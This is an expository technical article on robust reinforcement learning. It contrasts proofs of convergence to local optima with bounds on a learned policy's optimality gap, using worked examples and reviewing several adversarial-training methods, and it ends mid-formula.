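# Guarantees in robust reinforcement learning: convergence to a local optimum versus guarantees for the learned policy

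## What is a robust policy, and what can be guaranteed about it?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program makes a sequence of decisions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behavior to collect more reward in future. Much of this training happens in a simulator because there is little room for mistakes on a real robot or power grid, but no simulator matches the real system exactly. Robust reinforcement learning aims to train a program that still performs well when the real system differs from the simulator. Researchers have proposed many algorithms for this. Some have a proven bound on how far the result falls short of the best possible, some have only a proof that training converges to some result, and some have no proof at all.

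### States, actions and returns

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At each step, the environment is in some state s, and the program picks an action a and receives a reward r(s, a). In a common test problem, a cart has to balance a hinged pole. The state consists of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed, and an action might be a push to the left or right. The transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) give the chance of each next state s′ after action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier states or actions.

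A policy, written π, is a rule that assigns an action to every state, or a probability to every action in every state. Its return is the sum of the rewards it collects, with a reward k steps ahead multiplied by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives in two steps adds 8.1. Discounting also keeps the sum finite. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the return cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. Because the environment and often the policy involve chance, the quantity to maximise is the expected return V_{π,P}, where P denotes the environment's transition probabilities. The same policy can have a high expected return under one P and a low one under another.

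### The nominal model, the uncertainty set and the robust value

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises V_{π,P} for a single P, the nominal model, which is the simulator or estimated environment in which the policy trains. *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005) gives the basic reason for distrusting this model: the optimal policy can be very sensitive to the transition probabilities, and in many practical problems the estimates of those probabilities are far from accurate. Optimisation tends to make this worse, because the actions whose value the estimate overstates are the most likely to be chosen.

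The robust formulation replaces the single P by an uncertainty set 𝒫, a collection of environments against which the policy is meant to hold up. The robust value of a policy is its expected return in the worst of them:

V_π = inf over P in 𝒫 of V_{π,P}

Here "inf" (infimum) is the minimum, or the limit that the values approach if no environment attains it. The best achievable robust value is

V* = sup over π of V_π

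where "sup" (supremum) is the corresponding maximum. The difference V* − V_π is the optimality gap of the policy π, and a policy is ε-optimal if its gap is at most ε. Part of the literature minimises cost instead of maximising return. There the worst case is a maximum, the best policy has the lowest worst-case cost, and the gap is the policy's worst-case cost minus that lowest value.

A problem with one decision shows how the two objectives can differ. Suppose there are two actions, and the uncertainty set contains the nominal model and one alternative.

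| Action | Return in the nominal model | Return in the alternative | Robust value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 6 | 5 | 5 |

The nominal choice is a, and the robust choice is b. Mixing the two actions does not improve the worst case here. A policy that plays a with probability p has its worst case in the alternative, where it earns 5 − 5p, and this is largest at p = 0. So V* = 5, the gap of b is zero and the gap of a is 5. However, if the nominal model turns out to be correct, the return from b is 4 lower than the return from a.

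The example also shows the difference between a policy's robust value and its gap. The robust value V_π is a lower bound on the policy's performance, and the gap is how far that bound falls below the best one any policy could reach. Action b has a gap of zero but guarantees only 5, while a policy in a different problem might guarantee 50 and have a gap of 200.

Both numbers depend on the choice of 𝒫, which the definition leaves open. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2010) derives 𝒫 from a record of the system's past behaviour. The method constructs a confidence region that contains the unknown parameters with a chosen probability 1 − β, then looks for the policy with the best worst-case performance over that region. With probability 1 − β, the true environment lies in the set, and the policy earns at least V_π there in expectation. Often a designer instead picks a range of masses, frictions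 or delays that seems plausible. The robust value is still well defined, but it guarantees nothing about an environment outside the range. A larger set extends the guarantee to more environments but can lower V*, since the infimum runs over more of them.

### What the adversary may change

Researchers often describe the infimum as the choice of an adversary who knows the policy and picks the environment where it performs worst. This adversary represents the worst case and need not be a real opponent. Robust methods differ in what they let the adversary change.

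Most directly, the transitions themselves may differ from those in the simulator. If the pole is longer or the floor is more slippery, the same push in the same state leads to a different next state. The definitions above cover this case without changes.

The adversary may instead interfere with the action. The policy orders a push to the right and the motor delivers a push to the left, or an outside force adds to whatever the motor does. One can often rewrite this as a change of transitions. If the adversary replaces the chosen action a by another action a′ with probability α, the effective transition probabilities in state s become

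(1 − α) P(· | s, a) + α P(· | s, a′)

with the reward changing in the same way if it depends on the action. The uncertainty set then consists of all the environments that the adversary's replacements can produce.

The last case is interference with the observation. The environment behaves exactly as in the nominal model, but the policy receives a false reading of the state, perhaps through sensor noise or a deliberately altered camera image, and chooses its action for that false state. This case is harder to reduce to a fixed set 𝒫 because the adversary's possible effects in a state depend on what the policy would do in the states that the false reading can imitate. The adversary has no influence if the policy acts identically in all of those states, but a great deal if the action flips between neighbouring ones. Results about fixed sets of transitions therefore do not carry over without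 further work.

### Rectangularity

Even for a fixed policy, finding V_π means searching over environments, each of which consists of a probability distribution for every state-action pair. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), which states everything in terms of cost, cites the known result that without any assumption on the set of transitions, this computation is NP-hard, even approximately. No known algorithm solves the general case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and none exists unless P = NP.

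The standard remedy is to assume that the uncertainty set is rectangular. In an sa-rectangular set, the adversary can choose the distribution for each state-action pair without restricting its other choices, so 𝒫 is the product of one set 𝒫_{s,a} for each pair. In an s-rectangular set, the choices for different states are still separate, but the distributions for different actions in the same state may constrain one another. The replaced actions of the previous subsection fit either form. If the adversary sees the chosen action before deciding on its replacement, the set is sa-rectangular. If it must choose the replacement before seeing the action, that choice affects all the actions in the state at once, and the set is only s-rectangular.

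Physical uncertainty is often not rectangular. If the strength of gravity is unknown, changing that one number changes the transitions in all states together. A rectangular set that contains every such environment also contains environments in which gravity is weak when the pole leans left and strong when it leans right, so the policy must also perform well in environments that nobody considers possible.

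Another one-step problem shows how much sa-rectangularity can lower V*. In one environment, action a gives a reward of 10 and b gives 0, and in the other the rewards are reversed. A policy that tosses a fair coin earns 5 on average in either environment, and no policy does better in the worst case, so V* = 5. This pair of environments is s-rectangular because there is only one state. To make it sa-rectangular, we must let the adversary set the two rewards independently. This adds an environment in which both actions give 0, so V* drops to 0. Kitamura and colleagues give this excessive caution as the motive for weaker assumptions. Besides s-rectangularity, they discuss r-rectangularity, in which every transition distribution is a weighted mixture of r shared distributions. The weights are known, and the adversary chooses each shared distribution separately. Neither s-rectangularity nor r-rectangularity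 is a special case of the other.

### The robust Bellman operator

What rectangularity buys is the possibility of solving the problem one step at a time. Dynamic programming, the classical method for small decision problems, keeps a table V with one number for each state and repeatedly improves it by looking a single step ahead. In the robust version, for an sa-rectangular set, the update is

(TV)(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ · inf over p in 𝒫_{s,a} of Σ p(s′) V(s′) ]

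where the sum runs over next states s′. The map T from the old table to the new one is the robust Bellman operator. It differs from the ordinary Bellman operator only in the infimum: for every action it first finds the least favourable distribution over next states, and then takes the best action given that.

For example, suppose a machine earns 1 in each step while it runs and nothing once it has broken down. The chance of a breakdown per step is 0.1 in the nominal model and can be anything from 0.05 to 0.2 in the uncertainty set, and γ = 0.9. A running machine is worth more than a broken one, so the infimum is always attained at 0.2, and the update for the running state is V ← 1 + 0.9 · 0.8 · V. Starting from 0, V goes to 1, then 1.72, then about 2.24, and converges to about 3.57. With the nominal probability, it converges to about 5.26.

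The numbers converge in general, not just in this example, because the update T is a contraction, which means it brings any two tables closer by a fixed factor below 1. To see this, suppose two tables V and W differ by at most d in every state. Then for any distribution p, the expected next-state values differ by at most d, and so do their infima over p. Discounting shrinks the difference to at most γd, and taking the maximum over actions cannot increase it, so TV and TW differ by at most γd. A contraction has exactly one fixed point, and applying it repeatedly converges to that point from any starting table. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, a table of zeros is off by at most 10, and after 66 rounds the error is below 0.01.

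If 𝒫 is sa-rectangular, this fixed point is the true V* in every state. The update picks a worst distribution separately for each state and action, and sa-rectangularity ensures that these picks together form an environment in 𝒫. Without rectangularity, they may not. The operator is still a contraction if it uses the set of possible distributions for each pair, but its fixed point is then only a lower bound on V*, because the calculation allows the adversary combinations that 𝒫 rules out.

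The table also yields a policy that takes the action attaining the maximum in each state. If the table is within δ of V* everywhere, this policy has an optimality gap of at most 2γδ/(1 − γ). In the numerical case just given, 66 rounds produce a policy whose robust value is within 0.18 of the best, on a scale that runs up to 10.

Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, proved that under rectangularity all the main results of dynamic programming have robust counterparts, for both finite and infinite horizons. Nilim and El Ghaoui treated the same problem for finite numbers of states and actions. Their earlier conference paper, *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2003), described the uncertainty by bounds on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It showed that the robust recursion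 then has the same worst-case complexity as the ordinary one, despite the extra infimum. For small rectangular problems with known uncertainty sets, one can therefore compute an ε-optimal policy for any ε in time polynomial in the number of states and actions.

The table quickly becomes too large. Dividing each of the cart-pole's four measurements into 100 levels gives 100 million states, and doing the same for a robot arm with seven joints, each with an angle and a speed, gives 10^28. Problems of that size require function approximation, which replaces the table with a linear function or a neural network that has far fewer parameters. A program that learns from experience also has samples only from the nominal model, while the infimum ranges over environments it has not sampled. With function approximation and such limited samples, the contraction argument and the bound on the gap are no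 longer guaranteed to hold.

### The claim of 2020

Panaganti and Kalathil (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Least Squares Policy Iteration with Provable Performance Guarantees*, proposed an algorithm for this harder setting, replacing the table with a linear formula. In their conclusion they called earlier work on robust reinforcement learning with neural networks interesting and empirical, but wrote that such works "only provide convergence guarantees to a local optimum". They presented their own algorithm as one "with explicit theoretical guarantees on the performance of the learned policy" and, to their knowledge, the first to learn the optimal robust policy with function approximation and without an explicit model of the transitions.

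A local optimum is a policy at least as good as every policy close to it. Proving that training converges to one does not by itself bound how far the policy's value is from V*. A guarantee for the learned policy, in the sense Panaganti and Kalathil intended, is an upper bound on the gap V* − V_π for the policy that the algorithm returns. Whether the neural methods they had in mind come with even a proof of convergence to a local optimum, the weaker result, depends on the individual papers. The contrast raises the question of how far below V* the robust value of a local optimum can lie, which matters in practice because neural networks are the usual choice for problems far too large for a table.

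## What does convergence to a local optimum promise, and what does it leave open?

A neural-network policy depends on a long list of numbers θ, its parameters, and training adjusts them to raise an objective J(θ). In ordinary reinforcement learning J(θ) is the expected return in the nominal model, and in robust reinforcement learning it is the robust value. The gradient ∇J(θ) is the direction in which J rises most steeply, and its length ‖∇J(θ)‖ is the slope in that direction. Gradient ascent takes many small steps along it:

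θ_{k+1} = θ_k + η g_k

Here η is the step size and g_k is an estimate of the gradient from limited simulated experience. When θ holds the parameters of a policy, this is the policy gradient method. Much of the optimisation literature minimises a loss instead of maximising a return, but its results carry over with the sign reversed.

### The stationarity theorem

The first result of this kind for objectives of general shape came from Ghadimi and Lan (2013), in *Stochastic First- and Zeroth-order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Programming*. In its usual form, the theorem bounds the average squared gradient over K updates:

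(1/K) · Σ E[‖∇J(θ_k)‖²] ≤ C/√K

The constant C does not depend on K. The theorem assumes that J has an upper bound and is smooth, meaning its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. It also assumes that the estimates g_k are correct on average and that their variance is at most σ².

The proof is a budget argument. Smoothness implies that a small enough step raises J by at least (η/2)‖∇J(θ_k)‖² on average, minus a loss of at most Lη²σ²/2 from the noise. Over the whole run, J cannot rise by more than Δ, the difference between its highest value and its value at the start. Adding up all K steps and dividing gives

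average squared gradient ≤ 2Δ/(ηK) + Lησ²

A larger step reduces the first term and increases the second. A step size proportional to 1/√K balances them and yields C = 2σ√(2ΔL). If the step size stays fixed as K grows, the second term remains. Zhang, Koppel and colleagues (2019), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods to (Almost) Locally Optimal Policies*, derived a bound for policy gradients with such a term, proportional to the step size.

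This proof uses the highest value of J only to bound the total increase in J. No step compares θ_k with the best parameters, so the theorem gives no bound on the optimality gap.

For policies, Zhang and colleagues replaced the smoothness assumption with conditions that are easier to check. Rewards must be bounded, and the gradient of each action's log-probability must be bounded and change smoothly with θ. Their formula for L contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)³, which is a million for γ = 0.99, so C can be very large in tasks with a long horizon. Convergence is also slow. Reducing the slope itself to ε takes a number of updates proportional to 1/ε⁴, so halving ε takes 16 times as many updates. Drori and Shamir proved in *The Complexity of Finding Stationary Points with Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2019) that the plain method cannot do better without a combination of additional assumptions.

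### Which network, which run, which quantity

The theorem bounds the expected squared gradient averaged over all the networks that training passes through. At least one of them must therefore have a small expected squared gradient, but it need not be the last, which people normally save. *Demystifying the Myths and Legends of Nonconvex Convergence of SGD* (Dutta, Bergou and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an image classifier that takes roughly 600,000 updates to train. The standard analysis implies only that the gradient is near zero at one of those updates, and that one is hard to identify because the exact gradients are unknown. Ghadimi and Lan instead draw one of the K networks at random, and their bound holds for that random choice.

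Drori and Shamir showed why the theorem does not cover the last network. They considered any algorithm whose output is a fixed, continuous function of the points it visits and the gradients it receives, such as the last point or the average. For every such algorithm and every K, they constructed a smooth objective and a starting point for which the objective's slope at the output is at least 1/2. Without noise, an objective with one parameter is enough. It is flat on the far left and far right, with a slope in between. An algorithm that starts far out on either side receives zero gradients and stays there. As the starting point moves continuously from left to right, the output does too, so for some starting point it lands in the middle of the slope.

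This is a worst case, with a starting point tailored to the algorithm. Dutta and colleagues showed that long runs usually do better. With enough updates, the last 5% contain at least one point with a small gradient, and the share of such points near the end approaches one. But their proof requires about 400 times as many updates to guarantee such a point in the last 5% as to guarantee one anywhere in the run.

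Stronger results about the final point exist for minimizing convex losses, or equivalently maximizing concave objectives, where every local optimum is global. Even there, the guarantee for the final point can be weaker than for the average. Preobrazhenskaia, Sidorov and colleagues (2026), in *Last Iterate Convergence of AdaGrad-Norm for Convex Non-Smooth Optimization*, studied AdaGrad, a method that adapts its step size to past gradients. They proved that after N updates the worst-case error shrinks as 1/N^{1/4} for the final point, compared with 1/N^{1/2} for the average. These results do not apply to policies, because the return need not be a concave function of the policy. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, gave a small decision problem in which it is not concave, even when the policy is a table of action probabilities.

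The expectation E in the theorem is an average over runs, so an individual run can be worse. If the expected squared gradient is 0.01, up to one run in ten may still have a squared gradient of 0.1 or more. Ghadimi and Lan therefore added a second method, which compares the outputs of several independent runs. It finds a point where the gradient is small, with a probability that the user can choose.

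Finally, the theorem is about slopes, not returns, and the size of a slope depends on the units of the parameters. Rewriting the network in terms of φ = 10θ makes the squared gradient 100 times smaller but leaves every policy and its return unchanged.

### An example with two peaks

The following objective is invented. Suppose that a policy has only one parameter θ and that

J(θ) = 3·exp(−(θ − 2)²) + 9·exp(−(θ − 8)²)

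This function has a peak of height 3 at θ = 2, a peak of height 9 at θ = 8 and a valley between them near θ = 4.90. Gradient ascent with exact gradients and small steps climbs whichever peak is uphill from its starting point. A run that starts at 4.8 ends with a return of 3, and one that starts at 5.0 ends with a return of 9. If the starting point is random between 0 and 10, about 49% of runs end at the lower peak, with an optimality gap of 6.

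The gradient is also zero at the bottom of the valley, where the return is about 0.001. A run with exact gradients that starts there never moves, although a little noise would push it out. All three points satisfy the stationarity theorem, and so does a run that barely moves on the plain to the left of both peaks. At θ = −3, the slope is about 4·10⁻¹⁰, smaller than any practical threshold, and the return is close to zero.

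### Stationary points, local optima and global optima

A zero gradient is necessary but not sufficient for a local optimum of a smooth objective. A point with zero gradient may instead be a local minimum, like the valley in the example, or a saddle point, where J rises in some directions and falls in others. Many authors have blurred this distinction. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues reported a proof of convergence "to a locally optimal policy" for any differentiable function approximation in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning With Function Approximation*. Zhang and colleagues criticise "the misuse of the term locally-optimal policy" in this literature and say that the usual arguments establish convergence to a local optimum only if training starts close to it.

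They also proposed a modified method that takes a longer step at regular intervals, which amplifies the noise along upward-curving directions and so moves the parameters away from saddle points. It reaches an approximate second-order stationary point, where the gradient is near zero and no direction curves noticeably upward. The proof requires that the rewards be all positive or all negative, and that every small change to the parameters change the action probabilities. Many networks violate the second condition. For example, in a network with the common ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the policy unchanged.

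Even a second-order stationary point need not be a local optimum. At θ = 0, the function θ³ has zero slope and zero curvature, but it still increases to the right. Zhang and colleagues exclude such cases by also assuming that every saddle point has a direction of upward curvature. *Sample Complexity of Policy Gradient Finding Second-Order Stationary Points* (2020) treats convergence to a second-order stationary point as convergence to a local maximum, which is correct only under such an assumption.

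Getting from a local to a global optimum is harder. *Better Theory for SGD in the Nonconvex World* (2020) explains that researchers settle for stationary points because finding a global optimum is intractable for general objectives. In general, a local optimum can fall short of the global one by any amount. If the 9 in the example becomes 900, the lower peak stays where it is and its gap to the higher peak rises to 897.

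In reinforcement learning, a policy can have a tiny gradient and still be far from optimal. Agarwal and colleagues point out that if only a few states give a reward, a policy that never visits them has a zero gradient, however bad it is. Their example is a chain of H + 2 states in which only the last gives a reward. If the policy moves forward with probability below 1/4 in every state, then for a long enough chain the gradient is at most (1/3)^{H/4}, while the gap to the optimal value is at least about H/8. For H = 1,000, the gradient is below 10⁻¹¹⁹ and the gap is at least 125. Many of the higher derivatives are just as small, so methods for escaping saddle points do not help. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case of the robust problem in which the uncertainty set contains a single environment, so this counterexample also rules out a general bound on the gap for robust training.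 A bound needs extra structure, such as gradient dominance, under which a small gradient implies a small gap.

### Guarantees in order of strength

The two-peak example also helps compare the guarantees in the literature. The last column of the table lists where a run could end under each one.

| Guarantee | Content | Possible end points in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Measured returns only | Returns in the environments that someone tested | Any θ |
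| Training does not diverge | The parameters settle down or stay bounded | Any θ |
| Small gradient | J is nearly flat at some point of the run | 2, 4.90, 8 or the plain |
| Local optimum | No nearby policy is better | 2 or 8 |
| Global optimum in the limit | The gap tends to zero, with no stated speed | 8, eventually |
| ε-optimal policy | The gap is at most ε with a stated probability after a stated number of samples | Between 7.76 and 8.24 for ε = 0.5 |

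Proving that training does not diverge is a weak result because the parameters can converge to a point where the gradient is not zero. If the step size halves after every update, for example, the steps add up to a finite distance, so the parameters converge whether or not they have reached an optimum. A proof that the gradient approaches zero is stronger, but it does not always show that the parameters converge, because they can grow without limit. This happens with the softmax parameterisation, which gives each action a score and converts the scores into probabilities, because an action's probability approaches one only as its score grows infinitely larger than the others.

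Softmax policies also show why a guarantee of convergence in the limit is weaker than a guarantee for a finite number of samples. Agarwal and colleagues proved that exact gradient ascent on a softmax policy stored as a table converges to the best policy if training can start in every state. They did not prove a convergence rate for the plain method, and they conjectured that the number of steps it needs grows exponentially with quantities such as the number of states.

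Panaganti and Kalathil's conclusion, quoted earlier, would place the neural methods in this table's row for local optima. But the introduction to the same paper describes this line of work as empirical, without "any theoretical guarantees for the learned policies", which would place it in the row for measured returns.

A certificate, which is a proven lower bound on the performance of one trained policy, does not belong in this ordering. Suppose someone proves that the policy at θ = 2 earns at least 2.9. That bound is nearly exact, but the policy's gap to the optimum is still 6. The policy at θ = 8 is optimal even if the best bound anyone can prove for it is 0. A factory that needs a return of at least 2.5 from its controller would still have good reason to prefer the first policy, because the bound for the second is too low to assure that return.

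### What the local guarantee is good for

The stationarity theorem applies to a network of any size or architecture, as long as the objective is smooth and the gradient estimates are unbiased. The network need not be able to represent the best policy, and the number of states does not appear in the theorem. Zhang and colleagues note that many common policies satisfy the theorem's conditions on the policy, including those that add Gaussian noise to an action computed from bounded features.

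Under its assumptions, the theorem also rules out training that circles forever through steep regions or stalls in one. If the gradients are still large on average after a long run, either the run was too short for the bound to guarantee small gradients or an assumption is false, for instance because the gradient estimates are biased. With exact gradients and small steps, J never decreases, so an engineer can keep training a working policy without lowering its value under J, which for a robust objective is its worst-case value. With noisy estimates this holds only approximately, because individual steps may lower J.

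Zhang and colleagues add that local optima usually perform reasonably well, and sometimes about as well as the global optimum. This is an observation from practice, not a theorem, but research on supervised learning supports it to some extent.

### Are local optima good enough?

In supervised learning, a network learns from a fixed set of labelled examples, and its loss measures its errors on them. *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* (2014) reports experiments in which small networks often ended in poor local minima, while larger networks gave better and more consistent results. The paper's explanation is that in large networks, points with zero gradient and few downhill directions have a loss close to the global minimum. Intuitively, training gets stuck at a bad point only if no direction leads downhill, and more parameters provide more directions.

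Some theorems also suggest that local minima are less of a problem in large networks. Soudry and Hoffer (2017), in *Exponentially vanishing sub-optimal local minima in multilayer neural networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer, a squared loss and random inputs. They showed that if the hidden layer is wide enough, the regions of parameter space containing sub-optimal local minima become exponentially small in volume, relative to those containing global minima, as the number of examples grows. For deeper networks with the same loss, Kawaguchi, Huang and Kaelbling (2018), in *Effect of Depth and Width on Local Minima in Deep Learning*, showed that the values of local minima tend towards the global minimum value as depth and width increase. If this held for policies too, the lack of a bound on the gap between local and global optima would matter little for a large enough network.

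However, these results rely on a fixed set of examples, all of which contribute to the loss regardless of the network's output. In reinforcement learning, the policy determines which states it visits and therefore what it can learn from. A policy that never comes near the reward in Agarwal and colleagues' chain gets no usable gradient, even with a wider network.

Robust training adds another difficulty, because the minimum of several well-behaved functions can itself be badly behaved. Take two more invented functions, for the returns of a policy in two environments:

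V₁(θ) = 9·exp(−θ²) + 9·exp(−(θ − 8)²)

V₂(θ) = 9·exp(−(θ − 3)²) + 9·exp(−(θ − 8)²)

The return in each environment has two peaks of equal height, so in either environment alone, every local optimum is also a global one. The robust value is the smaller of the two returns. It is 9 at θ = 8, but it also has a local optimum of 0.95 at θ = 1.5, halfway between the peaks that the environments do not share. Ascent on the robust value from any starting point below 4 ends at this local optimum. From there, moving left raises the return in the first environment but lowers it in the second, and moving right does the opposite.

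The slope jumps from about +2.85 on the left of this point to −2.85 on the right, so the gradient is not small here and the theorem in its usual form does not apply. *Inexact Zeroth-Order Nonsmooth and Nonconvex Stochastic Composite Optimization and Applications* (2025) handles objectives of this kind, including minimax problems, by defining a substitute measure of how close a point is to being stationary, but its result still guarantees only closeness to a stationary point.

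*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) proves the usual theorem for policies that receive false observations, but under a stronger assumption. Roughly, for each policy, the adversary's problem must curve sharply enough around its solution to make the worst case locally unique, which rules out ties like the one at 1.5. The bound is a constant over √K plus a second term that reflects how far the adversary in training falls short of the strongest one. This second term does not shrink as K grows. The paper calls the limit a first-order stationary policy and includes a curvature condition in the definition, but the theorem bounds only the gradient.

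In the setting Li and colleagues study, the adversary may only show the policy false states in which the best action is the same as in the true state. The best ordinary policy is therefore also the best robust policy, so a loss of return caused by poor stationary points can be separated from one that robustness itself requires. They constructed a problem in which training against the strongest adversary ends at a robust policy that does poorly even without attacks. Measured from the lowest possible return, its return without attacks is less than half that of an ordinarily trained policy. They attribute this to "sticky" stationary points that the adversary adds and that ordinary training does not have. The construction proves that such problems exist, but not that they are common. In their simulated robot tasks, adversarial training also lowered the return without attacks, but it raised the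 return under the worst attack, so by the robust measure it still found better stationary points than ordinary training did.

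## How do neural robust methods train, and does the training converge?

Gradient ascent on the robust value requires finding, at each step, the environment in which the current policy does worst. For a small table and a rectangular uncertainty set, the robust Bellman operator computes this worst case exactly. For a neural network in a physics simulator, exact computation is infeasible, so methods built on networks use a substitute that takes less computation, such as a second network that learns to disturb the first, or the worst of a few simulators. Four such methods, published between 2017 and 2020, are among the works that Panaganti and Kalathil had in mind. Their experiments, on simulated robots and with small networks, are now dated, but later work still builds on their training schemes.

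### Taking turns with an adversary

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) observed in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* that errors in a simulator act like extra forces. If the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, the robot's foot behaves as if something were pushing against its motion. They therefore added a second policy, the adversary, rather than list every mass and friction coefficient that might be wrong. The adversary applies forces to chosen points on the robot and receives the negative of the agent's reward, where the agent is the policy that controls the robot.

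Let θ be the agent's parameters, φ the adversary's, and J(θ, φ) the expected return when the two act together. The objective is

max over θ of min over φ of J(θ, φ)

The inner minimum is the robust value of θ when the uncertainty set contains every pattern of forces that the adversary's network can produce. The designer controls the size of this set through the maximum force. Training proceeds as follows:

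1. Both networks start with random parameters.
2. With φ fixed, the agent plays a batch of episodes against the adversary, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm updates θ to raise J. This happens N_μ times.
3. With θ fixed, the two play new episodes, and the same algorithm updates φ to lower J. This happens N_ν times.
4. Steps 2 and 3 alternate for a set number of rounds, and the agent's last network is the result.

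Each half of a round is ordinary reinforcement learning, because a fixed adversary is part of the environment. Pinto and colleagues updated the policies with trust region policy optimisation, a policy gradient method that limits how much one update can change the policy. Both networks had two hidden layers of 64 units, and training ran for 500 rounds on most tasks.

The paper describes repeating the alternation "until convergence" but does not prove that it converges. It cites earlier proofs that a game of this kind has an equilibrium value, which is the same whichever player commits first, and names that value as the goal. Those proofs do not show that alternating updates of two networks reach this value. The value can also depend on which player commits first when each player is restricted to the policies that one network can represent.

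The evidence is therefore experimental. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* trained 50 policies for each task from different random starts. On four simulated robots, adversarial training gave a higher average return than ordinary training even when nothing disturbed the robot. The adversarially trained policies also did better in tests with changed masses and friction, and in a test where a new adversary trained against the finished agent. This last test comes closest to measuring the robust value, but it gives only an upper bound because training may have missed a stronger adversary.

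The adversary's maximum force must be chosen carefully. According to Pinto and colleagues, very large forces make learning unstable, and in the extreme case the adversary can always prevent the agent from completing the task, so the agent has nothing to learn from.

### Averaging over the uncertainty set

Derman, Mann and colleagues (2018), in *Soft-Robust Actor-Critic Policy-Gradient*, considered the worst case too cautious a target. Their method needs no adversary. The designer assigns fixed weights ω to the environments in the uncertainty set, and training maximises the weighted average

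J̄(π) = E over p drawn from ω of J_p(π)

where J_p(π) is the policy's long-run reward per step in environment p, without discounting.

The algorithm is an actor-critic method, so it trains a policy (the actor) together with an estimate of the value of each state (the critic). The agent acts in the nominal model. After each step, the algorithm compares the critic's estimate for the current state with the reward received plus the critic's average estimate for the next state, where the average is taken over the transition probabilities p̄ of the weighted mixture. It uses the difference to update both the critic and the actor.

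This paper proves that for any ε there is a δ such that, if the critic's approximation biases the gradient by less than δ throughout training, the algorithm converges with probability one to within ε of a local maximum of J̄. The theorem gives no convergence rate, and it assumes a linear critic, suitably shrinking step sizes, and environments in which every policy can reach every state from every other. The experiments used this algorithm only on a toy problem with seven states. For the cart-pole and pendulum tasks, Derman and colleagues put the averaged update into two neural methods that the theorem does not cover, deep Q-networks and deep deterministic policy gradient, with constant learning rates.

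It also concerns a different objective from the robust value. In the one-decision problem from the beginning (returns of 10 and 0 for action a, 6 and 5 for b), a weight of 0.6 on the nominal model gives an average of 6 for a and 5.6 for b. Action a therefore maximizes the average, but its optimality gap in robust value is 5. So even a proof of convergence to the global maximum of J̄ would not bound the gap.

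Another problem is that the derivation equates J̄ with the long-run reward in a single environment with transition probabilities p̄. This is correct if the environment draws new probabilities at every step, but not in general if it draws them once and keeps them. Suppose a machine earns 1 per step while it runs, and a broken machine returns to service with probability 0.5 per step. If the chance of a breakdown is 0.1, the long-run reward is about 0.83, and if it is 0.9, the reward is about 0.36. These rewards average 0.60, but the average breakdown probability of 0.5 gives a reward of 0.50. Since the algorithm works with p̄, the safest reading is that the theorem applies to the averaged environment.

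### The lowest of three predictions

*Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2019) still optimizes for the worst case, but its uncertainty set contains only three versions of the simulated robot, for example with three different pole lengths. The objective is the lowest expected return over the set, minus a penalty for departing too far from a reference policy.

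The agent again acts only in the nominal model. For each recorded state and action, all three simulators compute the next state, the critic evaluates each result, and the lowest value enters the critic's training target:

target = r + γ · min over i of Q(s′_i, a′_i)

Here Q(s, a) is the critic's estimate of the worst-case return after action a in state s, s′_i is the next state in version i, and a′_i is the action the policy chooses there. Maximum a posteriori policy optimisation then shifts the policy towards actions with high Q, again limiting the change per update.

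This target takes a new minimum at every step, so it treats the uncertainty set as sa-rectangular, although the length of a real pole doesn't change between steps. The target also relies on the simulators being nearly deterministic. For example, if three identical environments each lead to a state of value 0 or 1 with equal probability, the true worst-case value is 1/2, but the lowest of three independent draws averages 1/8.

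Mankowitz and colleagues proved that the robust Bellman operator remains a contraction when the penalty is added. They also derived a bound for value iteration, the procedure that applies this operator again and again. After N rounds, the policy π_N that takes the best action according to the final values satisfies

‖V* − V^{π_N}‖ ≤ 2γε/(1 − γ)² + 2γ^{N+1}/(1 − γ) · ‖V* − V_0‖

where V_0 is the starting table, ‖·‖ is the largest difference in any state, and ε is the largest error that function approximation introduces in any round. This is a bound on the optimality gap, for the objective with the penalty, and so the kind of statement that Panaganti and Kalathil found missing.

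The bound does not apply directly to the neural algorithm, which is not value iteration. The algorithm makes many small updates to the critic at recorded states and changes the policy gradually. Even if the bound did apply, nobody can measure ε over all the states of a robot. The bound is also very sensitive to ε. With γ = 0.99, the first term is 19,800ε, so an error of 0.01 allows a gap of 198. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no return exceeds 100, so a bound of 198 is uninformative.

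In experiments by Mankowitz and colleagues, the robust version outperformed the ordinary one on all nine simulated tasks under perturbations not used in training. Training the ordinary version for three times as many episodes did not help. The nominal model was always the mildest member of the uncertainty set, while the tests used stronger perturbations. When the team moved the nominal model closer to the test conditions, the ordinary policy improved, but the robust one still did at least as well.

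### Several adversaries at once

Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) asked whether one learned adversary is enough in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*. Suppose a robot has to walk east and the adversary controls the wind. If the current adversary always makes the wind blow from the north, the robot can learn to lean north, and it will fall when the wind comes from the south. With several adversaries, a robot that leans into one adversary's wind can still be knocked over by another's.

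Their objective uses n adversaries with separate parameters:

max over θ of min over φ₁, …, φₙ of (1/n) · Σ J(θ, φ_i)

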